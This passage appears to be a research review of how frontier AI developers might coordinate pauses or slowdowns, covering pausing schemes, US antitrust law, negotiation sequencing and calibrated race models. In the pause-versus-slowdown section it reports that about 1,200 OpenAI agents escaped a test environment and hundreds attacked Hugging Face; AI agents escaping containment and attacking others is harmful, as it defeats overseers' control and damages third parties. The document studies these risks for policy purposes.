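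Outside money helps, and a government or foundation that contributed 7.2 on average would cover the gap in the example. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, later gained a fund through which richer countries paid poorer ones to comply. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join more costly.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, showed that when members cannot refuse to take part, a group can reach the efficient decision without outside money, using payments that give each member a reason to report honestly. Some members may end up worse off. For example, a company that values the inspection body at 2 might have to pay 5 for it.

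### Coordinated pausing and phased slowdowns

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a conditional scheme for AI developers. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones. Other developers are told about the failure and pause their own similar work, and none of them publishes related research. The developers then investigate the capability, add precautions, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

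The agreement therefore takes effect when a danger is discovered, not when a set number of parties sign. Under this rule, a company loses less by reporting a failed test, because its rivals have to stop too. But companies that passed their tests also lose time, so they have a reason to dispute the result or claim that their models are not similar to the one that failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme for developers to pause. In the first, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the second, the developers sign a contract with each other. In the third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, promising to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or a rival's has failed. In the fourth, a law requires them to pause. Only the law would compel a developer that does not want to take part, such as one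 that thinks the danger is small.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, an online essay, proposes a minimum gap between a company's frontier releases. Each company first delays its next release by, for example, two weeks. The minimum gap then grows by two weeks after each release until it reaches a ceiling, such as 12 or 24 weeks. A company that had released a model every six weeks would wait 8, 10 and then 12 weeks, so its third release would come 12 weeks later than on its old schedule. The company would use the extra time for outside testing and review.

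Small steps limit what a company loses if a rival breaks the agreement, since the others can shorten the time between their releases again. Release dates are also public, so checking them requires no inspectors. The essay suggests that Chinese companies might accept, because a few extra weeks are small compared with the several months by which they trail the American frontier. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the party that insisted on racing was sometimes one that was behind.

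The plan's main weakness is that it limits releases but not training. A company could keep developing at full speed and keep its best models for internal use. Rivals would then learn less about its progress during the longer gaps between releases, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model that kind of delay can make cheating worthwhile. Unreleased models can also do harm. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. A minimum gap between releases would not have stopped OpenAI from building or testing that model.

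### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se and will not consider any justification for them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that a court could see a signed pausing agreement as an agreement to restrict output.

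The commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that make a pact credible to its members also help a plaintiff, because they show that an agreement exists and what it requires, as Felstead points out. A participation threshold might not protect the signatories, because in criminal cartel cases the Justice Department treats the agreement itself as the offence, whether or not anyone has acted on it. On that reasoning, four companies could be at risk of prosecution while still waiting for a fifth to sign.

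Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards monitored pauses that follow a failed test, because the harm from frontier AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects them as restraints that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks the companies should have emphasised joint safety protocols and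 let slower releases follow from them.

Holland & Knight similarly find that a court would view a promise to slow down together much less favorably than joint investment in safety research where each company sets its own timeline. The second arrangement is legally safer, but it doesn't give a cautious company the assurance it needs that its rivals will slow down too. Without that assurance, the company is in the same position as A to E before anyone offered them a pact.

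On 18 September 2026, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for coordination and leaders of the other three publicly supported it. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. If a court adopted their theory, even an open exchange of conditional commitments would be legally risky for the companies.

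The legal analyses broadly agree on which arrangements carry more risk. The last column below adds what a company would learn about its rivals from each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | What a company can expect of its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low | Nothing definite |
| Companies share incident reports, vulnerabilities and test methods | Low | Evidence about the danger, but no restraint |
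| Each contracts with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Significant, but easier to defend than a direct agreement | A pause after a failed test |
| Companies sign a pausing agreement | High | A pause on the agreed terms |
| A law requires pauses | None for obeying it | A pause backed by legal penalties |

Sharing technical information is relatively safe under antitrust law, partly because the government has approved something similar. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing model vulnerabilities, but not for coordinating release dates or the pace of development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge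 joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and lets the ventures limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause and suggests amending it.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. It relaunched the programme in July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*).

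According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, the department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered in September 2026 to meet any frontier lab with a concern and said that none had asked. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this "moat-digging" and suspects that established companies want protection from competitors. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext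 for standards that restrict competition.

Felstead argues that a statute requiring pauses at specified capability levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also remove the veto that makes voluntary pacts fragile. But he sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law. The Defense Production Act may offer an intermediate route. It lets the president approve voluntary industry agreements for national defence and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. Under either route, developers beyond the reach of American law would still be outsiders.

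## Whom to approach first: sequencing a negotiation

A negotiator who wants five companies to accept a speed limit will often have to talk to them one at a time. Sequencing means choosing the order in which to approach them and what to tell each one about the others. The order can matter even if every company gets the same terms. A company that hears a rival has signed has less reason to fear that the rival will race, and may also think better of the measure.

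### Working backward from the hardest party

James Sebenius of Harvard Business School recommends a method called backward mapping. Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, adapted from one of his articles, describes roughly these steps:

1. List the parties already involved and those who might join, with their interests and what each would do without a deal.
2. Estimate how hard and costly it would be to win each party's agreement, and how much that agreement is worth.
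3. Work out who influences whom, who tends to defer to whom, and who owes whom something.
4. Take the party that is hardest to persuade and critical to the deal. Ask which of the others would need to be on board already to give the best chance of a yes.
5. Ask the same question about the hardest party in that group, and keep going back until there is someone to approach now.

Suppose company E is essential to the agreement and will sign only after D, whose safety testing it respects. D will sign only if a government agrees to enforce the limit. The negotiator should therefore approach the government first, then D, then E. Company A may be the most eager to sign, but if nobody defers to A, signing it early won't help persuade E.

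Sebenius's historical case is the coalition that the United States built after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Israel looked like the strongest US ally in the region, so the common advice to sign up allies first would have meant approaching Israel first. But Israel's formal membership might have kept many Arab states out, so the United States excluded it formally, relied on its tacit support, and started negotiations with other parties. The case shows why "allies first" is an unreliable rule, although it doesn't prove that this order was necessary, because nobody knows what the Arab states would have done under a different one.

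Sometimes the target won't talk. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Have you chosen the right counterpart?*, Sebenius and his co-author David Lax advise negotiators to first ask whether they are dealing with the right person.

### When an endorsement persuades

Backward mapping requires the negotiator to judge why one party's agreement would lead another to agree. One possible reason is that the agreement is evidence that the measure is sound. Suppose company B starts by putting the probability that the measure is sound at 0.5, and will join only if its estimate reaches at least 0.7. The negotiator can first approach either a demanding company or an easy ally.

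| | Demanding company | Easy ally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it joins a sound measure | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance that it joins an unsound measure | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Overall chance that it joins | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B's estimate if it joins | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| B's estimate if it refuses | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The demanding company joins a sound measure in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of all cases and an unsound one in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. If it joins, the probability that the measure is sound is 45/60 = 0.75, so B joins too. The easy ally is more likely to join, but it would also join most unsound measures, so B still refuses even if it joins.

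Approaching the demanding company first gives a 60% chance of winning B over. In the other 40% of cases, the demanding company refuses and B's estimate drops to about 0.13. Two later endorsements, each as informative as the demanding company's would have been, would raise it only to 0.56.

B's estimate still averages 0.5 across the two possible answers. Asking the demanding company first works only because a yes raises B's estimate above its threshold, so it is a poor idea when the other company is already above its own. A company that started at 0.8 would sign if asked immediately, but its estimate would fall to 0.36 if it first saw the demanding company refuse. A negotiator should therefore get binding signatures from willing parties before risking a public refusal.

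### Persuading a group through one member

Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole's *Consensus building* (2007) works out whom a sponsor should persuade when a group must approve a proposal. Each member will gain G or lose L if the proposal goes ahead, and at first nobody knows which. The sponsor can give a member a detailed report, which the member can study at a cost c to learn whether it would gain or lose.

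If G is 3, L is 7 and c is 0.6, a member's behaviour depends on its initial probability of gaining:

- **Below 0.2 (c/G)**, the member rejects the proposal without reading the report.
- **From 0.2 to 0.7 (L/(G + L))**, it is an opponent, but it will read the report.
- **From 0.7 to 0.91 (1 − c/L)**, it will approve unread, though it would read the report if it had the chance.
- **Above 0.91**, it is a "champion" and approves without reading.

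A champion's support persuades nobody, because the others know that it hasn't checked.

Suppose five companies start with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 that a measure will benefit them, and that any measure that benefits one of them also benefits every company that started out more favourable. All five must approve, and each needs an estimate of at least 0.7 to do so. If a company that started at p reads the sponsor's report and approves, the estimate of the company at 0.5 rises to 0.5/p, which reaches 0.7 only if p is no higher than about 0.71. The sponsor should therefore take the report to the company at 0.7. If that company approves, the rest follow, so the chance of success is 70%. Taking the report to the company at 0.5 first would succeed only 50% of the time.

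Caillaud and Tirole call the company at 0.7 the informational pivot. It is the most favourable member whose considered approval is still credible enough to win the last vote needed. If four approvals were enough, the sponsor would need to convince only the company at 0.6, and the pivot would be the company at 0.85. The voting rule can therefore change whom to approach first.

More goodwill can also hurt the sponsor. If the company at 0.7 had started at 0.75, its approval would lift the last company only to 0.67. The sponsor would have to rely on the company at 0.6 instead, and the sponsor's chance of success would fall from 70% to 60%.

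All this works only if a proposal that benefits one member is more likely to benefit the others. If one company's gain is no evidence that another would gain, the sponsor has to persuade each sceptic separately. If their interests conflict, one company's approval suggests that the other would lose. AI developers probably have both shared and conflicting interests, since a disaster would hurt all of them but a pause could help those that are behind. A leading company might reasonably treat a trailing rival's enthusiasm for a pause as a warning. Caillaud and Tirole also assume that there is only one sponsor and that nobody circulates evidence against the proposal.

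### When the parties bargain over terms

In 2020 the European Commission bought Covid-19 vaccines in separate deals, starting with AstraZeneca and ending with Moderna. Münster and Reisinger (2026), in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, note that joint talks would have been illegal because the manufacturers were competitors. They study a principal who negotiates with two agents that differ in bargaining power, which is their chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

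To illustrate the result, suppose a testing body sells membership to two companies, negotiating with each separately. The strong company names the fee in its negotiation 80% of the time and the weak company does so in its own 20% of the time. Otherwise, the body names the fee. A company that joins alone gets a benefit of 1. When both join, each gets 2 if members learn from each other's results, but only 0.6 if membership is valued mainly for being exclusive. The table gives the body's expected income.

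| Order of talks | Members help each other | Members harm each other |
|---|---|---|
| Weak company first | 1.96 | 0.62 |
| Strong company first | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| Both at once, with neither seeing the other's result | 2.00 | 0.60 |

When members help each other, the body prefers to start with the weak company, because it is more likely to name the fee in those talks and can then charge for the benefit that the later deal will bring. When members harm each other, the body would have to compensate the first member for the later deal, so it prefers to start with the strong company, which usually names its own fee.

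Sebenius advises getting the easy parties to agree first when players benefit from agreements with others. Münster and Reisinger agree for many such cases, though very large benefits can reverse the order. They also find that starting with the stronger party always produces the larger total gain when the two are otherwise alike, so the order that suits the principal may be worse for the group. The easy ally was useless in the endorsement example because B wanted evidence about the measure, whereas here each company wants the other as a fellow member. A negotiator therefore has to know whether a company cares about the evidence or about who else joins.

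Münster and Reisinger rule out renegotiation and assume that the parties know each other's payoffs. When payoffs are private, the order in which the parties are approached can reveal information. *Information Acquisition and Strategic Sequencing in Bilateral Trading* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2015) models a buyer who wants two goods from different sellers, such as adjoining plots of land. Everyone knows that the pair is worth 1 to the buyer. Each good alone is worth nothing with probability q and one half otherwise. The buyer can learn these separate values in advance, and the sellers can see which of them the buyer visits first.

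Once the buyer has paid one seller, the other can charge the full value that the second good adds. An informed buyer therefore prefers to begin with the good that is useful by itself. The first seller can infer from the visit that its good is the useful one, and may raise its price. If q is 0.6, a buyer known to be informed expects to gain nothing, while one known to be uninformed expects to gain 0.08. If q is 0.8, the first seller has to offer a discount to keep the buyer interested, and the expected gains are 0.065 for the buyer known to be informed and 0.02 for the one known to be uninformed.

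By the same reasoning, the first AI developer that a government visits may conclude that its signature is especially valuable and ask for more. Krasteva and Yildirim suggest letting an uninformed third party set the order or letting the sellers choose their own places. Their result assumes that the sellers set the prices and that the buyer cannot return to a seller whose offer it has rejected.

*Payoff Uncertainty, Bargaining Power, and the Strategic Sequencing of Bilateral Negotiations* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2011) presents an earlier model with uncertain payoffs. In this model, the order of negotiations matters to the buyer only when worthwhile trades might fail. In that case, the buyer starts with the weaker seller if the sellers' bargaining powers are far enough apart, but with the stronger one if both are strong.

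### Offers that change what outsiders get

A company's price for joining also depends on what it would get by staying out. In the earlier example based on Barrett's treaties, a company got 5 if all five joined but 8 if it alone stayed out. Suppose a foundation publicly offers to pay each company for joining, whatever the others do. A company that expects the other four to join needs at least 3. If each company's restraint is worth only 2 to the foundation, the foundation will not pay that much, even though everyone would be better off if all five joined.

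Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, proves a general version of this result for a principal who offers contracts to any number of agents. When offers are public, the principal contracts for too little activity if the contracts benefit agents who don't have one, and too much if they harm those agents. The problem disappears if the principal can make each contract depend on the other agents' replies and threaten anyone who refuses with the worst available outcome. The pact that needed all five signatures was such a threat. The principal must be able to commit to the threat, which works less well in large groups, where someone may fail to reply by accident.

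Sometimes companies would join if they expected others to, so the problem is to convince them that others will. The two cautious companies in the first worked example could both race out of mistrust, because either would lose 2 by holding back while its rival raced. If a funder pays the first company slightly more than 2 to hold back, restraint becomes its best choice whatever its rival does. The second company can see this and holds back without being paid. Making both companies the same offer would cost the funder twice as much.

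Economists call this divide and conquer. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that forbidding a principal to offer agents different contracts reduces the total it can sign up when agents are more eager to sign as more others do. Requiring identical terms for every AI developer could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. But the funder in the example could promise to pay the first company only if its rival raced. If the promise worked, the rival would not race and the funder would pay nothing.

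With two companies, the cheapest to guarantee is the one that would lose least by holding back alone. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* derives the best ranking for a large class of games, including some public goods games. In all these schemes, some party must accept less than an otherwise similar one gets. *Contracting for Coordination* reviews research on how a principal's worry about bad coordination can lead to this inequality.

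A principal can also put pressure on agents who would rather not sign. Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, assume that an agent without a contract does better when more of the others also have none. If the principal can approach each agent only once, it first makes good offers to several agents at once, then approaches the rest one by one with much worse offers, close to what the last free agent would get alone. If the principal can return to agents, they can sometimes delay it but cannot hold out forever, even though the model allows them to coordinate.

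Whether this applies to a safety measure depends on the assumption about outsiders. It might fit a pact whose members refused to trade with non-members, since outsiders would have fewer trading partners as the pact grew. In the Barrett example, staying out becomes more attractive as others join, so a negotiator who left the holdouts until last would give them the strongest position.

### Open or confidential approaches

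Confidentiality can limit the damage from a refusal. In the endorsement example, suppose the negotiator reports a yes from the demanding company but conceals a no, and B thinks there is an even chance that the negotiator asked at all. If B hears nothing, its estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.39, compared with 0.13 after a public refusal. If a company's estimate started at 0.8, it would fall only to 0.72, and the company would still join. But if B were sure that the negotiator had asked, silence would be as damaging as a refusal.

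Hiding the order can also weaken parties that might hold out. *Fooling all of the people some of the time* (Thomas Noe and Jun Wang, 2004) analyses a buyer who needs highly complementary goods from several sellers. If the talks are confidential, the buyer can randomise the order and sometimes do better than in public talks. A seller that knows it is last can demand most of the remaining value, but one that doesn't know its place in the order risks ruining the deal by asking for too much. The best amount of uncertainty is smaller when the sellers together have more bargaining power.

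*On the role of confidentiality and deadlines in bilateral negotiations* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2012) similarly finds that a buyer does at least as well negotiating in private as in public. With complementary goods, the advantage of privacy is likely greatest when sellers are strong bargainers, their offers expire quickly, or the goods are only weakly complementary.

In *Consensus building*, a sponsor can gain by leaving members unsure whether anyone has read the report. Suppose a measure will either benefit both companies or harm both, each company puts the chance of benefit at 0.6, and the payoffs are as before. If the sponsor openly gives the report to one company, they approve the measure 60% of the time. The sponsor could instead secretly give it to A in 26% of cases, to B in another 26%, and to nobody otherwise. A company without the report would then think the other was just likely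 enough to have read it that approving was worthwhile. The chance of approval rises to 79%, but in 19% of cases the companies approve a harmful measure that neither has checked. Caillaud and Tirole acknowledge that the method fails if the companies tell each other what the sponsor asked them to do. A negotiator who needs the companies' trust for later inspections would be unwise to try it.

Public offers also have advantages. The second company in the divide-and-conquer example holds back only because it can see the guarantee given to the first. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if they are private and an agent that receives an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about what others received. Segal also points out that if A agrees to cheaper terms because it expects B to join, a principal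 dealing in private may be tempted to drop B and save the money. Private talks are therefore better for finding out what each company would accept, but the commitments themselves usually need to be public or at least visible to the other signatories.

In the testing-body example, simultaneous offers earned slightly more than sequential ones when members helped each other, because no party could learn that another had refused. Simultaneous offers also prevent a company from reacting to a rival's endorsement. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, find that when a decision-maker only wants to collect information from informed advisers, consulting them in sequence can be as good as consulting them all at once, but no better. The advisers in their model all have the same information, whereas rival AI developers do not.

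### What a planner has to know

A planner who wants to use endorsements needs to know B's threshold and starting estimate, and how often B thinks the endorser would accept an unsound measure. Small errors in these figures can spoil the plan. In the example, B believed that the demanding company would join an unsound measure 30% of the time. If B's figure were actually 40%, the endorsement would raise its estimate only to 0.69, just short of the 0.7 it needs, and the planner would have risked a damaging refusal without persuading B.

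Mistaking the reason for an endorsement is worse. Suppose B thinks the demanding company is behind in the race and supports measures that hurt the leader. If B expected it to join 90% of the time when the measure was bad for B and 30% of the time when it was good, the same endorsement would lower B's estimate of the probability that the measure is good for B from 0.5 to 0.25. A record of two companies making similar decisions doesn't show who defers to whom, because both may have reacted to the same news. The order in which AI companies responded to safety proposals in 2026 is ambiguous for the same reason.

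None of these works tests backward mapping on real multi-party talks, or applies sequencing to AI developers or to states negotiating over AI. The closest field evidence that Krasteva and Yildirim cite is about land purchases and hiring. Property developers pay a premium for land when they are assembling plots, and central plots may sell for more than plots at the edge, perhaps because developers can redesign a project to avoid an edge plot. In a study of hiring at a large utility company, the order of interviews made no difference to who got the job. The land studies support the idea that an essential party can hold out for more, but they don't show that a negotiator can predict which company will follow another into a safety agreement.

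A planner could record in advance how likely each company was to sign with and without a given rival on board, but each company would face only one of those situations. A single negotiation with five companies would therefore give the planner very few chances to test those estimates.

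## Simulations with numbers put in

The models so far show the direction of an effect, and sometimes where it reverses, but seldom its size. To estimate the size, a modeller has to give every parameter a number, a process economists call calibration. The modeller takes some numbers from data, chooses some by judgement, and adjusts the rest until the model reproduces a chosen scenario, so the adjusted numbers are not measurements. A calibrated model can show that one policy would cut risk four times as much as another if the scenario were right, but it can't show that the scenario is right.

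### A race between three companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calibrates a model of a race between three companies. The model covers the takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

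Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. Using capable models adds risk every month, and training stronger ones adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later hazards to about 36% of what they would otherwise be. A company that slows down therefore knows more about safety at each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level, exposed to the risk from use.

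A disaster at any company destroys the prospects of all three. If there is no disaster, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5, so a company that arrives a year before both rivals wins it 55% of the time.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H. (The probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−H).) A racing company weighs that month as follows:

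1. Its own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces the total by V/3.
2. The delay costs it 0.25% of its payoff, because Gan discounts future payoffs at 3% a year.
3. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5%.
4. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.3%.

A common rule slows all three companies together, so no company's chance of winning changes and the whole of V counts. Their joint payoff rises with any delay for which V is at least 0.25%. With N companies, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and a contest sensitivity κ, V must be at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π for delay to benefit a racing company, and at least r for a common rule to benefit the companies jointly. The table gives the results.

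| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

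The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, assumed the 50% research share, and then set κ at 0.075 so that racing companies would choose that share. The model therefore provides no evidence about how fast real companies race. The other rows are its results, and they show what would change if the first row were true.

The common rule is also more extreme than "69 months" suggests. It cuts the share of computing power used for research more than 800-fold, to 0.06%, which is close to a ban on capability research. The takeoff period grows less than fourfold only because computing power keeps doubling. By the end, 0.06% of the total is more than three times the computing power a racing company used for research at the start.

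The companies tolerate such a long wait partly because Gan uses a low discount rate and leaves revenue from customers out of their payoffs. At a discount rate of 9% a year, the common rule's hurdle would be 0.75%, the same as in the lottery case, so the rule would give 55 months and a 12% risk.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan says the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. In the same example, the risk is 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses that figure to set the value of safety research, assuming that such a regime is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. These are all judgements, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

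The growth rate of computing power has a firmer basis. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, cites research finding that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But that figure describes training runs rather than all the computing power a company owns, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue if a slowdown left companies with less use for new chips.

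Because the 75% figure is so uncertain, Gan also recalibrates the model with a full-speed risk of 25%, the probability that Samotsvety forecasters gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The next table compares the two cases, using "the contest" to mean the companies' rivalry for the prize. The other reason they race is that each ignores two thirds of the reduction in hazard that its delay would bring if all three delayed together.

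| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month's delay (V) when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| The same, if Gan removes it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The gap is the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The order in which the two causes are removed matters because each multiplies the other's effect. A company that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, were three times as large. Neither 91% nor 39% is therefore the true share. The comparison suggests that if the danger were lower, softening the rivalry would help relatively less, and making each company answer for all the harm it risks would help relatively more.

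A smaller prize would directly reduce the rivalry. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, with κ unchanged, racing companies would put 8% of their computing power into research and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. The windfall clause from the one-shot models works the same way.

### Where the calibration fails

No value of κ makes companies choose the assumed 50% research share if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, the risk after the 12-month pause is above about 49%, or more than about 79% of the danger comes from using models rather than training stronger ones.

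The first two limits are close to estimates that people hold. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, and the calibration fails for some of them. A short takeoff spreads the same 75% risk over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous. With a 9-month takeoff, a company whose rivals put 50% into research does better by either almost stopping or racing at the 95% limit. If Gan instead keeps κ at 0.075, companies race at the 95% limit.

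Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan expects a full-speed takeoff to carry a higher risk than these estimates, which don't assume one. But at a 10% risk, a month's delay is worth 0.63%, less than the 0.75% hurdle that remains when a lottery awards the prize. Companies would then put more than half their computing power into research even though they would gain nothing by arriving first.

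Where the calibration works, the direction of its results is fairly stable when the inputs change. For example, doubling the takeoff period to 36 months gives a common rule that lasts 84 months and leaves a 4% risk. These checks keep the model's structure, including the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates with time. If it did not, delay would only add exposure, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

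### Why one company's restraint achieves little

If one company alone adopts the common rule's 0.06% share, its third of the hazard nearly disappears. If its rivals stayed at 50%, the risk would still be about 61%. Instead, they slow to 35%, because each now has almost an even chance of winning and gains slightly less from another month's lead. The risk falls to 57%, and the total reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

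Rivals don't always slow down when one company does. With three companies and a prize worth less than 3B, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. A voluntary pledge by all three to slow down would also fail, since each would gain by returning to a faster pace. The companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't watch each other and retaliate as those in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

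Full openness removes the race in this model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would bring forward the shared arrival date and the shared hazard in the same proportion, so each would weigh the two as a common rule does, and the companies would settle on the same 0.06% average share without a regulator. Publishing test scores, by contrast, could make a close race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A rival can use a published finding to catch up, whereas it learns from a score only how far behind it is.

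Openness in practice would fall well short of this. A delayed release gives the publisher a head start, companies could keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the companies published. Gan also doesn't model misuse by outsiders, which could make publishing dangerous capabilities harmful even if publishing them ended the race.

### Audits that leave speed free

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

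Audits could still reduce the risk. If they led every company to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset some of the benefit by putting the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The same safety share under a common rule would lower the risk to 4%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if companies kept to their old speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. In Stafford and colleagues' model, speeding up in this way could cancel the improvement entirely.

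The conclusion about speed follows largely from how Gan's model represents an audit. An auditor whose findings could stop a training run would be limiting speed, even if the agreement called this an audit. Audits might also reassure cautious companies about their rivals, but the companies in Gan's model have nothing to learn about each other.

For this working paper, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports checking all the output.

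### Companies that copy success

The companies in Gan's model calculate their best choice, whereas parties in evolutionary game theory imitate whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a population of 100 AI developers. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and some start out safe, then copy their rival's previous move.

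From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's. It copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is the strength of imitation. If β is 0.1 and the other earns 10 more, the probability is 73%. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails.

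The race lasts W rounds for a safe developer. Safety costs c per round, and skipping it makes a developer s times as fast. In each round, the developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which developers split if they finish together. A developer that never takes precautions loses everything with probability R. In each round, there is also a probability f that the unsafe developers are found out and earn nothing from the market. For a group of N developers, of which k are safe, the payoffs from the market in one round are

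safe: −c + (1 − f)b/(k + s(N − k)) + fb/k

unsafe: (1 − f)sb/(k + s(N − k)).

If all N developers are safe, each gets b/N − c. In this simplified version, the unsafe developers are either all found out or all missed.

Suppose there are five developers, b is 6, c is 1 and s is 1.5. If all five take precautions, each gets 0.20 per round. If one skips them, it gets 1.64 if it isn't found out and nothing if it is. The other four get 0.09 each if it isn't found out and 0.50 each if it is. Leaving aside the prize and the risk of disaster, skipping precautions is unprofitable only if f, the chance of being found out, is above 88%.

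### When regulation helps and when it harms

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market. With s at 1.5, two unsafe developers share the prize just as two safe ones would, but reach it 1.5 times as fast. Safety therefore gives them a higher combined payoff only if R is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%.

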